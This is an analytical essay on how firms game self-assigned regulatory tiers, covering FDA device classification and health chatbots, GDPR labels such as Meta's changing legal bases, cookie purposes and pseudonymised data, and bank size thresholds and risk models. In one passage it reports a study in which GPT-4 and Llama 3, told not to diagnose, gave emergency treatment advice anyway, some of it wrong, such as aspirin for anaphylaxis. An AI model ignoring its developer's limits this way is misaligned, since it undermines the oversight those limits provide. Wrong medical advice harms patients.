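A reviewer helps only by catching mistakes. Suppose a program gives wrong advice for 50 patients in every 1,000. In one clinic, a doctor who studies each case catches 40 of the errors, which leaves 10. In another, a doctor with a full waiting room might catch only 5, which leaves 45. If that second doctor also overrules correct advice for 10 other patients, 55 people get the wrong care, compared with 50 if the clinic had followed the software. The program could have the same legal class in both clinics.

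Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn that this mistake occurs in many fields. Lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's weaknesses add a person to the process without working out what that person is there to do or whether the combination performs better. The person might be there to correct errors or only to take the blame for them, and these jobs need different working conditions.

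The FDA's guidance deals with part of the problem. It warns that automation bias, or over-reliance on software, gets worse when a decision is urgent, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition. A program that estimates a patient's general risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape regulation, but one that predicts an event within 24 hours can't. The agency also recommends giving doctors a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, and flagging missing inputs.

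But the fourth condition concerns what the maker intends the software to allow. A company can meet it by building a screen that makes review possible, then sell the program to clinics where nobody has time to read the screen. The guidance says only that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. Reviewers are most likely to lower risk when they have time to disagree, have evidence that doesn't come from the software, and face no penalty for overruling it. None of these appears on a label, and the clinic controls most of them, but the maker classifies the product before any clinic has bought it.

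### What makers advertise and what models do

If claims decide the tier, it matters whether a company makes the same claims to everyone. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) examined whether makers told the FDA and their customers the same thing about their devices' use of AI. The researchers manually reviewed the devices that the agency cleared by the 510(k) route from November 2021 to March 2022, and found 119 with substantial software and a public summary of the application. They then compared those summaries with the devices' marketing.

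The marketing and clearance summaries agreed for 96 devices, or about 81%. Clark and colleagues called 15 devices (12.6%) discrepant because their marketing used AI-related language, but their clearance summaries didn't mention AI and they weren't on the FDA's public list of AI devices. Another 8 (6.7%) were "contentious" because their marketing hinted at AI with words such as "smart". One discrepant device, an ultrasound system for measuring blood flow in the brain, was advertised as having "cutting-edge AI", but its summary mentioned only an algorithm.

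This is limited evidence of gaming. All 119 products had been cleared as devices, so none had escaped that tier, and the sellers of some of the 15 may have been exaggerating to customers rather than hiding anything from the agency. The categories also depend on vocabulary, since the word "algorithm" in an advertisement could count towards a discrepancy. The review does show that an authority that reads only the application will sometimes get a different account of a product than customers do.

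Language models raise a harder problem, because their makers don't write the outputs in advance. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two popular models would stay outside the device category when told to. The details here come from the preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024). The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama 3 that they were decision support tools without FDA authorisation and must not give specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, especially in emergencies. In each of five medical specialties, each model then received one request about preventive care, one about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an overdose, and one plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran each request five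 times, which gave 25 responses per model for each kind of request.

| Request | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama 3, device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 36% |

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but this seems to conflict with their table, which lists aspirin as Llama 3's suggestion for anaphylaxis and for opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither. In other cases, breaking the instruction was clearly the better outcome, as when GPT-4 recommended adrenaline for anaphylaxis.

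Both models are more than two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the products of late 2026. The test also covered only five scenarios and one wording of the instruction. Still, it distinguishes a developer's stated purpose from the model's behavior, which a claims-based rule treats as the same thing. A developer can sincerely write "not for diagnosis" into a model's instructions, and the model may still diagnose.

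### Health chatbots in 2026

This gap grew more important in January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, and the chatbot helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes the product as supporting medical care but "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." It also reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare carries a similar disclaimer, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

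The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students, argues that the disclaimer shouldn't keep a chatbot from being regulated as a medical device. When the FDA determines intended use, it may consider a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. The paper argues that OpenAI knows people ask about symptoms, so if it leaves out safeguards against self-diagnosis, that is a design choice and evidence of intended use.

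The FDA made a similar argument in July 2025, when it told WHOOP that disclaimers couldn't outweigh design. The exemptions also fit a chatbot poorly. The one for decision support covers only software for professionals. The wellness policy for wearables excludes products that refer to specific diseases, and a chatbot can't easily explain a medical record without naming any. Without these exemptions, OpenAI relies on its stated intent and the FDA's willingness to accept it, though the agency has other policies under which it leaves some patient-facing software alone. Its January guidance on decision support clarified little, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists consumer tools and AI among the topics the guidance doesn't address.

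In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper sorts them by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) summarises it. Neither depends on advertising. But the scheme is for products that are already devices, and the Chamber, which represents businesses, asked the FDA to keep it that way. A chatbot whose maker successfully disclaims diagnosis would never reach the two scales. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

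### Drafting a test that rests on claims

A seller's claims are a reasonable basis for a tier when the product does one thing and its description steers how people use it. The maker knows the tier before launch, and the regulator can check it by reading the claims. A general-purpose model does thousands of things, and a sentence on a website steers how people use very few of them. If the model's tier depends on claims, developers will probably add disclaimers everywhere and leave its behaviour much the same.

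The clause should therefore list design, advertising and known use, as well as the label, as evidence of purpose. If only the label counted, WHOOP's disclaimers would have settled the matter in May 2025. The authority should also be able to compare what a firm tells it with what the firm tells customers. This broader test creates uncertainty, since specialist lawyers and the FDA read the same statute in opposite ways. A drafter can reduce that uncertainty by naming the functions that put a product in the upper tier whatever the maker says, along with the exceptions. "Estimates blood pressure, unless..." is easier to apply than an argument about what a measurement is inherently associated with. The FDA's wellness policy already contains one such test. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) points out that a glucose sensor that pierces the skin is not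 low-risk, however its maker describes it.

It also helps if staying in the lower tier costs a firm sales. A firm will give up a phrase that customers barely notice, but it will hesitate to give up the claim that sells the product or a feature that users would miss. For AI, a rule could require a chatbot to refuse to diagnose if its maker says it isn't meant for diagnosis, and compliance could be tested with ordinary users' questions, much as Weissman and colleagues did. The rule would need a tolerated failure rate and an exception for emergencies, where refusing could kill someone. If a firm qualifies for the lower tier by relying on a human reviewer, the reviewer could be tested by planting known errors and counting how many are caught.

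Finally, the drafter has to decide who can change the boundary between tiers. The Cures Act exclusion stayed the same throughout the WHOOP dispute, but the FDA changed its position on blood pressure through guidance, which doesn't bind the agency or anyone else. This let the FDA correct a position that many thought mistaken. It also gave a company under a warning letter a reason to wait for more favorable guidance. If an agency must publish its reasons and take comments before moving a product type to a lower tier, it can still correct its mistakes, and firms have less reason to delay compliance in the hope of a change.

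## When a firm's account of its role and its data sets its duties: the GDPR

WHOOP and the FDA disagreed for about a year over what one feature was for. Firms have much more to describe under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers almost anything an organisation does with information about people, from collecting it to deleting it. Firms classify their own role and data without prior approval, and an authority usually reviews those classifications only after a complaint or a leak.

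Four of these labels determine most of a firm's duties:

| Question | Heavier label | Lighter label | What the lighter label saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone be identified from the data? | Personal | Anonymous | Every duty in the GDPR |
| Who decides why and how to use the data? | Controller | Processor | Finding a legal basis, informing people, answering their requests |
| What permits the use? | Consent | Contract or legitimate interests | Asking, and losing the people who refuse |
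| Is the use likely to be high-risk? | High risk | Not high risk | A written impact assessment |

The organisation holding the data is the first to judge whether they are personal. When one firm handles data for another, their contract usually states which is the controller and which is the processor. A controller "determines the purposes and means of the processing", and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a payroll company does for an employer. Processors still have to keep data secure. If a processor starts choosing the purposes, Article 28 makes it a controller for that work, whatever the contract calls it.

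The controller also picks the legal basis for using the data. Consent must be freely given, and people can withdraw it. The contract basis covers uses necessary to provide what a person signed up for, such as giving a courier the customer's address. The legitimate interests basis covers uses where the person's rights don't outweigh the benefit to the firm, and people may object to those uses.

Finally, the controller decides whether it needs an impact assessment, which describes the planned use, its risks and the safeguards. It has less freedom here, because national authorities publish lists of uses that always need one. Under their joint guidance, a use that shows two of nine warning signs, such as scoring people or handling data on a large scale, usually needs one too. But a controller that decides it needs no assessment doesn't have to tell anyone.

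### Meta's changes of legal basis

Meta, formerly Facebook, shows people advertisements based on what they do online. Before the GDPR, it said its users had consented to this. When the law took effect, the company made the advertising part of its terms of service and relied on the contract basis instead. Users still clicked a button to agree, but they could no longer refuse the advertising and keep their accounts. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints the same day.

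| Basis | In use from | Main decision against it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 25 May 2018 | Irish Data Protection Commission, 31 December 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Legitimate interests | 5 April 2023 | European Data Protection Board, 27 October 2023 | Under 7 months |
| Consent, or a paid subscription | November 2023 | European Commission, 23 April 2025 | About 17 months |

The Irish commission led the first case because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. In a draft decision of October 2021, the commission accepted that Meta could in principle rely on the contract. Other countries' authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, overruled the draft in December 2022. The Irish commission then fined Meta €390 million for Facebook and Instagram together and gave it three months to comply. Meta said it would appeal.

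Meta claimed legitimate interests instead of going back to consent, and let users object. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, ruling on a German competition case, rejected that basis for personalised advertising without consent. Ten days later Norway's data protection authority imposed a temporary ban, backed by a fine of one million kroner (under €100,000) a day. Meta announced on 1 August that it intended to ask for consent, and in October the EDPB extended the ban across Europe.

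In November, Meta began asking users to consent to personalised advertising or pay €9.99 a month on the web, and more on a phone. Meta relied on a remark in the July judgment that a platform could offer people who refuse an equivalent service "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In April 2024 the EDPB said that large platforms would mostly fail to get valid consent this way. The decision in the table's last row came under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalised alternative. In that decision, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the months before November 2024, when Meta added a free version with less personalised advertising. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users a clearer choice between full and limited personalisation from January 2026.

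noyb complained on the first day, so detection was not the difficulty and *p* in the earlier inequality was close to one. Relabelling could still be profitable because the benefit accumulated every month, while the fine came once, at the end. If *g* is the extra monthly profit from the lighter label and *T* is the number of months it lasts, the firm gains when g × T is greater than the fine. Spread over the 55 months of the contract basis, the €390 million fine was about €7 million a month. Meta reported roughly $26.7 billion in European revenue for 2022, or $2.2 billion a month, nearly all from advertising. That figure includes countries outside the EU, and nobody has published *g*. But if avoiding consent was worth even half of one per cent of that revenue, it was worth more than the fine. If the decision had taken six months, *g* would have had to exceed €65 million a month for relabelling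 to be profitable.

Meta's first choice was at least arguable, since its lead regulator provisionally accepted it. The second is harder to defend as uncertainty about the law, because Meta chose another way of avoiding consent just after the EDPB had rejected the first. The Court's judgment, four weeks before Meta's announcement, probably mattered more than Norway's daily fine, which penalized delay but was tiny for Meta.

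### Cookies declared under the wrong purpose

Meta's case covers one well-advised company, but cookie labels can be counted across thousands of firms. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a site needs consent for all cookies except strictly necessary ones. Labeling a cookie "necessary" therefore lightens the site's obligations, and the site's operator chooses the label.

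In 2022, Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues, in *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection*, compared those labels with the cookies that sites really set. They scanned nearly six million domains for five commercial banner services that list a purpose for each cookie, and collected usable data from 29,398 sites. Their automated browser accepted everything, visited ten random pages on each site and recorded what appeared. They then looked for wrong purposes in three ways:

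- Google Analytics cookies have a well-known purpose, which is measuring how visitors use a site. On 8.2% of sites, the banner gave at least one of them another purpose, and 2.7% of sites, or about 800, called one "necessary".
- Many sites use the same cookies from outside companies. On 30.9% of sites, the purpose given for at least one such cookie contradicted a two-thirds majority of the other sites.
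- On 2.3% of sites, the banner listed the same cookie under several purposes.

On 36.4% of the sites, at least one cookie had a wrong purpose. This is a poor measure of gaming because it includes errors that don't benefit the site, such as filing an advertising cookie under analytics when both need consent. The majority can also be wrong. The 2.7% is closer to what a drafter wants to know, though it covers only one company's cookies and some of those sites surely made honest mistakes. The sample also leaves out sites with no banner, or with one that doesn't list purposes.

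Many operators ignored the labels altogether, so the low figure doesn't mean that most classify honestly. A firm has little reason to relabel a cookie if it can openly break the rule without penalty. Bollinger and colleagues found that, before the visitor had chosen anything, 69.7% of sites set cookies that they themselves declared non-necessary. Among 9,446 sites using one of the banner services, 66.4% set cookies of a kind the visitor had just rejected. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, studied a later sample of 97,000 sites popular in the EU. They reported that 65.4% of the sites offering a way to reject cookies probably collected data from people who used it.

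Cookies are easier to regulate in one respect, because software can check a cookie's declared purpose against the cookie itself. Bollinger and colleagues trained a program to infer a cookie's purpose from its name, contents and behaviour. It agreed with the declared purpose 84.4% of the time, about as often as a database that experts had built by hand over ten years. The program isn't accurate enough to prove a violation, but an authority could use it to choose which sites to inspect.

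### Data that are personal for one holder and anonymous for another

A firm avoids the most duties by labelling its data anonymous, and in September 2025 the Court of Justice changed how many lawyers understood that label. The case began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It replaced their names with random 33-digit codes and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB kept the information that linked codes to names, and Deloitte had no access to it. Replacing names with codes and keeping the link separate is called pseudonymisation.

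The SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte, which led to five complaints. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The SRB replied that what Deloitte received wasn't personal data.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". Whether they are personal depends on who holds them and what means of identification that holder is reasonably likely to use. The comments Deloitte received from the Single Resolution Board (SRB) could be anonymous for Deloitte if it was unable to undo the SRB's safeguards and those safeguards really prevented it from identifying the people who wrote them by other routes, such as matching the comments with other data. A route doesn't count if it is illegal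 or would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The case concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which the courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a software company. The records remain personal data for the hospital. They may be anonymous for the company if it can't get the key or work out the names. If the company passes them to an insurer that can match the treatment dates with its own claims, they are personal data for the insurer, and also for the company when it makes that transfer.

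The SRB still lost its main argument. The Court of Justice of the EU decided that the duty to tell people about the recipients of their data arises at collection and depends on whether the collector can identify those people. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to mention Deloitte. The Court then sent the case back to the lower court, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

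### A refinement or a way out

The Court's best argument for the relative test is that some duties require a firm to know whose data it has, and a firm that can't identify anyone can't carry them out. The test also rewards a precaution that, unlike a change of wording, lowers risk. A firm that receives coded records without the key can do less harm with them than one that receives names.

Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, sees the judgment as a careful refinement. On her reading, a recipient can't call data anonymous just because someone else pseudonymised them, and the party claiming anonymity apparently has to show that re-identification is reasonably ruled out. She also finds gaps in the judgment. The Court considered what the intended recipient could do with the data but not what an intruder could do after breaking into the recipient's systems. A firm can also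 harm people without learning their names, for instance by singling out a person's profile for different treatment.

The EDPS had argued in court that the relative test would let firms remove data from the law's protection. The judges answered that data become personal again when they reach someone who can identify the people in them. This deals with the legal status of a later transfer, but someone still has to notice it. A recipient that considers its data anonymous may keep no record that an authority could inspect. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* points out, data protection authorities had long treated pseudonymised data as always personal. That rule covered some harmless data, but an authority could apply it without knowing what other information the recipient had.

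*Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, cites a case in which Google described data it had collected as anonymous technical information, but investigators found personal communications from identifiable people. Data from which Google could identify people would also be personal under the Court's test, so the case is weaker evidence against that test than it first appears. It does show why the holder's own description of its data needs to be checked.

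EDRi was responding to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would write a relative test into the GDPR. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, data would fall outside the GDPR for any holder that couldn't identify a person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The Commission would also gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

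Supporters said the new definition mostly restated the case law. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) disagreed in a joint opinion in February, warning that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, removed the definition from their draft the same month. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, Spain and Poland, urged them to restore it, but the Council's position, agreed in October 2026, keeps the current definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation standards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own position.

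Keeping the definition leaves the judgment in place, because the relative test is the Court's interpretation of the existing words. An earlier Council of the EU working paper would have built on that test by having the EDPB set criteria for effective pseudonymisation. The dispute is now mostly about how much of the test to put in the statute and who fills in the details.

### Who answers for a pupil's data

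Role labels cause a different problem, because two organisations can each say the other is responsible. Microsoft's terms for Microsoft 365 Education, an online package it sells to schools, treat the school as the controller and Microsoft largely as its processor. This fits the school's formal role, since it decides to use the software and chooses which pupils get accounts, but it can't negotiate the terms or see most of what the software records.

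In June 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a pupil who had asked what data Microsoft held. By noyb's account, Microsoft referred the request to the school, which could supply only the little data it had. The pupil had a clear legal right of access throughout, but it took sixteen months to establish who had to honour it. In October 2025 the authority found that Microsoft had violated that right and had used pupils' data for its own purposes, and it ordered Microsoft to provide the information.

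The GDPR already defines a controller by what it does, so a better definition wouldn't have helped this pupil much. The EU AI Act could produce similar disputes, since it also divides duties by role and, as Yew and colleagues note, puts most of them on the provider. A drafter can reduce the harm by making the firm that holds the relevant information responsible for it until an authority settles the roles. The two firms can still share the costs by contract, but neither can refer members of the public to the other.

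Meta's case shows the need for a rule about what happens after an authority rejects a firm's classification. The authority could hold the firm to the strictest classification until it approves a less strict one. Under such a rule, Meta would have had to ask for consent in April 2023 rather than November. The rule would give firms a reason to want a quick decision. It would also be hard on a firm whose second argument is sound, so the authority would need a deadline for ruling on that argument.

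## When size or a bank's own model sets the tier

WHOOP and Meta argued mostly about words, but a bank's duties depend mostly on amounts of money. A bank that wants lighter duties can keep its total assets under a size limit, move assets to where the rules count them for less, or lower its own estimate of their risk.

Most bank rules concern capital. Suppose a bank makes €100 million of loans, using €92 million from depositors and other lenders and €8 million from its shareholders. The €8 million is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. Depositors lose nothing if borrowers fail to repay €5 million, but if the shortfall is €10 million, the bank can't pay everyone back, and the government may have to step in.

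The first international agreement on capital, Basel I (1988), set the minimum at 8% of "risk-weighted" assets. A bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk, such as 100% for an ordinary company loan or 50% for a home mortgage, and adds up the results. So €100 million of company loans requires €8 million of capital, and the same amount of mortgages requires €4 million. Shareholders want a higher return than depositors because they take the first losses. Banks therefore regard capital as expensive and try to use less of it.

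### Staying under $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, set stricter rules for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. They had to run annual stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical recession, and set up risk committees with independent directors. They also had to report to a new consumer protection agency, and the act capped the debit card fees they charged shops. Banks with more than $50 billion faced further capital and liquidity rules and had to write annual plans for how they would be wound down.

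Many banks stayed just below the $10 billion threshold. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) studied the sizes of American banks from 2001 to 2019. Before the act, there were 109 banks with $10–11 billion in assets for every 100 with $9–10 billion, and afterwards there were 42. The paper found no such bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, which are equally round numbers but triggered no duties.

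They then worked backwards from the bunching to the cost of the rules. The calculation depends on the bank that is indifferent between shrinking to the threshold and paying to be above it. If *T* is the threshold and *S* is the size this bank would choose if there were no threshold, then

**cost, as a share of annual profit = 1 − (1 + ln(S/T)) × T/S**

where ln is the natural logarithm. At the $10 billion threshold, S was about $11 billion, which gives a cost of about 0.4% of profit. The bank gives up 9% of its assets and loses very little, because the last assets it adds are the least profitable. To fund them, it has to pay more for all its deposits. By the same formula, though, a bank that would naturally have $20 billion would lose 15% of its profit by shrinking to $10 billion.

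The estimated costs were 0.41% of profit at $10 billion and another 0.11% at $50 billion. For a $50 billion bank, that is about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. In surveys, banks reported costs of 1.8% to 9.9% of profit. If 9.9% were right, the formula implies that banks with a natural size of up to about $17 billion would have shrunk to $10 billion. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate the survey figures to win lighter rules. Their own method relies on the usual smoothness assumption, and it measures cost net of anything a bank gains by complying. Even so, a drafter should treat an industry's survey of its compliance costs as an upper estimate.

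The banks really were smaller, so their reclassification is hard to call gaming. But giving up a tenth of its assets freed a bank from all the new duties at that threshold, and can't have reduced the danger it posed by nearly as much.

The duties also measured size in different ways. The cap on card fees used a bank's assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank could in principle avoid it by shrinking for one day. The stress test used the average of four quarters. The consumer agency stopped supervising a bank only after the bank had stayed below $10 billion for four quarters in a row.

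In 2018 Congress relaxed the act and freed most banks with less than $250 billion in assets from its stress tests. The estimated cost then fell by about half at $10 billion, where the cap on card fees still applied, and almost disappeared at $50 billion. These estimates use only one year of data and can't show whether the change was wise, because bunching disappears when a threshold stops mattering, whether or not the firms have become safer. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, below the new $250 billion line. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own slow supervisors, but also the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law.

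### Moving the asset somewhere else

Before the 2008 crisis, large banks set up separate companies, called conduits, to buy assets that would take three to five years to pay off, such as bundles of mortgages. Conduits paid for these assets by selling short-term debt, mostly to money market funds, and replaced that debt every month or so. By July 2007, they had $1.3 trillion of this debt outstanding, twice as much as in January 2004.

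Investors accepted a low interest rate because the bank guaranteed repayment, and the type of guarantee determined how much capital the bank needed. A "credit guarantee" covered investors whatever happened to the assets, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned the assets. A "liquidity guarantee" covered investors only if the assets weren't in default. American regulators required no capital for a liquidity guarantee until 2004, and a tenth of the full amount after that.

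Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how banks made the second guarantee work like the first. The banks chose a definition of default that was met only late, for example when a rating agency downgraded the assets below investment grade. The debt lasted only a few weeks, so investors who saw trouble coming could almost always collect from the bank before the assets were officially in default.

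The table applies the paper's figures to $1 billion of assets. It assumes that shareholders want 5% a year more than short-term lenders do and that a conduit earns 0.1% of its assets, a rate based on the fees two banks disclosed.

| | On the bank's balance sheet | In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, after 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $80 million | $8 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $4 million | $0.4 million |
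| Yearly earnings | $1 million | $1 million |
| Yearly result | $3 million loss | $0.6 million profit |
| Bank's loss if the assets lose 5% | $50 million | $50 million |

The business made sense only because of the lower capital requirement. When the crisis began in August 2007, investors stopped renewing the debt and the banks had to pay. No investor with a liquidity guarantee had lost money by the end of 2008, and 97.5% of all conduit debt stayed out of default. Nobody has published the total losses on the assets, but Acharya and colleagues calculate that if the assets lost between 5% and 15%, the banks and other firms behind the conduits would have lost $68–204 billion, including $52–154 billion at commercial banks. Outside investors would have lost $2–5 billion. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state bank, had guaranteed $12.5 billion of conduit debt with $1.3 billion of capital, and it needed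 a bailout within nine days of the start of the run.

There is good evidence that banks used conduits to save capital, though conduits might have had other attractions. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for any others, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Elsewhere, large banks with less equity relative to their assets used liquidity guarantees more. The researchers found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which offered the same protection but saved no capital. They admit that an 8% capital requirement wouldn't have covered every loss, but it would probably have stopped banks from setting up conduits.

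An attempt to close the gap also failed. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts in similar vehicles, American accounting rules began to require banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets. But the rules exempted a conduit if an outsider took on its *expected* loss, meaning the probability of default multiplied by the loss if it happened. Defaults had been rare, so this amount was tiny. One estimate put it at 0.1% of the assets, or $1 million on $1 billion. Banks sold the expected loss to outsiders and kept the risk of a large loss. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of debt this way, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

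### Letting banks measure their own risk

Basel I required banks to hold as much capital against a loan to a risky company as against a loan to a safe one, which gave them a reason to prefer the risky company and its higher interest rate. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks replace the fixed risk weights with ones based on their own estimates, most importantly the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula converts that probability into a risk weight, so a lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital.

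Supervisors had to approve a bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, which took years. In the meantime, a bank's estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans but not others, although it reported estimates for both. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this difference to test the estimates. Their data cover loans of at least €1.5 million from 1,603 German banks. The tests of the models cover 2008 to 2012 and only the 45 banks that adopted the new approach. Those banks made about half the loans.

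They compared banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two banks, and supervisors have approved the relevant model at only one of them, so only that bank's estimate determines how much capital the bank must hold. The two estimates should be similar, but estimates that determined capital were 22–29% lower. If the bank still waiting for approval put the toolmaker's chance of default at 0.50%, the other would typically put it at 0.36–0.39%. For a typical loan, a difference of this size cuts the capital requirement by roughly 12.5–17.5%.

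The lower estimates were also wrong. Loans under the approved models had an average estimated default rate of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted, depending on the year. The other loans had a higher average estimate, 2.6%, and defaulted slightly less often. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the formula had used actual defaults.

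A recession would have affected both groups of loans, so it is unlikely to explain why the approved models looked too optimistic by comparison. The banks also charged more interest on the loans under the approved models (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. The risk estimates were lower when a bank had more to gain, for instance because it was short of capital.

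Still, the study doesn't show that anyone falsified a number. Estimates for existing borrowers didn't drop significantly when their loans moved to the new approach. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues write that their paper isn't about outright fraud, and think the new incentives made the models worse at measuring risk. A loan officer may have less reason to record a bad impression of a borrower if doing so raises the bank's capital requirement. A rule against false statements would not prevent most of these errors.

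### The output floor

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. Under the output floor, part of the Basel III reforms agreed in 2017, the total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights and €60 billion under its own models. At 8%, it would need €8 billion of capital under the standard weights and €4.8 billion under its models. The floor raises the €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Once the models' result is below the floor, lowering the estimates further doesn't reduce the capital the bank needs.

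The floor doesn't make the models more accurate. If the bank's true risk is €60 billion, it has to hold capital against €72.5 billion and has less reason to choose safe borrowers. If its true risk is €90 billion, it can still report €72.5 billion. A drafter who adopts a floor limits how far banks can understate their risk, but accepts that some banks will have to hold more capital than their risk warrants.

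The EU has applied the floor since January 2025, starting at 50%. The adopted schedule sets it at 55% for 2026 and raises it to 72.5% in 2030, so it wouldn't yet affect the bank in the example. Temporary relief for some mortgages and for loans to companies without credit ratings runs until the end of 2032.

This schedule may change. In July 2026 the Commission published *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), a plan for wider banking reform. In the accompanying *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness*, it calls the floor a backstop for "excessively low modelled capital requirements", but promises to assess the floor's impact and examine the temporary relief. Legislative proposals are due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Commission communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector* (2026). Walker's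 *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) reports that, of the options under discussion, making the relief permanent would cut capital requirements most by 2033.

The United States adopted a stricter rule earlier in the Dodd-Frank Act, under which large banks must meet the standard requirement even if their own models produce a lower one. American regulators withdrew their 2023 plan for the rest of Basel III and issued three new proposals in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The proposals came without a deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

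### Why splitting a cash deposit is a crime

Bank customers can also stay below thresholds by splitting up their transactions. American banks have long had to tell the Treasury about cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, to help it find money laundering and tax evasion. A customer with $27,000 could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Each deposit is lawful on its own, and before 1986 several courts held that customers who did this had broken no law.

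Congress then made the splitting itself an offence, known as structuring, in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. The report is meant to help investigators find out whether money came from crime. If prosecutors first had to prove that it did, a customer could escape conviction by preventing the report that would have helped them prove it.

Prosecutors have to prove that the customer knew the bank had to report large cash transactions, and that the customer split the money to prevent a report. They don't have to prove that the money came from a crime. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop took in commits no offence.

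For a few months in 1994, prosecutors also had to prove that the customer knew splitting was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf had brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay a gambling debt. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the jury was not required to find that he knew this was a crime. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

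The broad offence caught people it wasn't aimed at. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses because of their deposit patterns, and in 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that most of the cases it sampled involved legally earned money. A 2019 law limited such seizures to money from an illegal source or money that someone had split to hide another crime.

If a bank knows that several cash deposits on the same day are for the same person, it has to add them together and report the total, with no need to prove intent. The offence of deliberately splitting deposits is needed only for splits that this rule misses, such as deposits on different days.

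### Which lessons carry over to AI

Supervisors watch large banks all year, and outside auditors check their accounts. The German supervisors approved every model and required yearly checks, but the models' estimates were still too low. AI developers count their own compute and run many of their own safety tests under much lighter supervision, so a drafter has little reason to expect their figures to be more accurate than the banks'.

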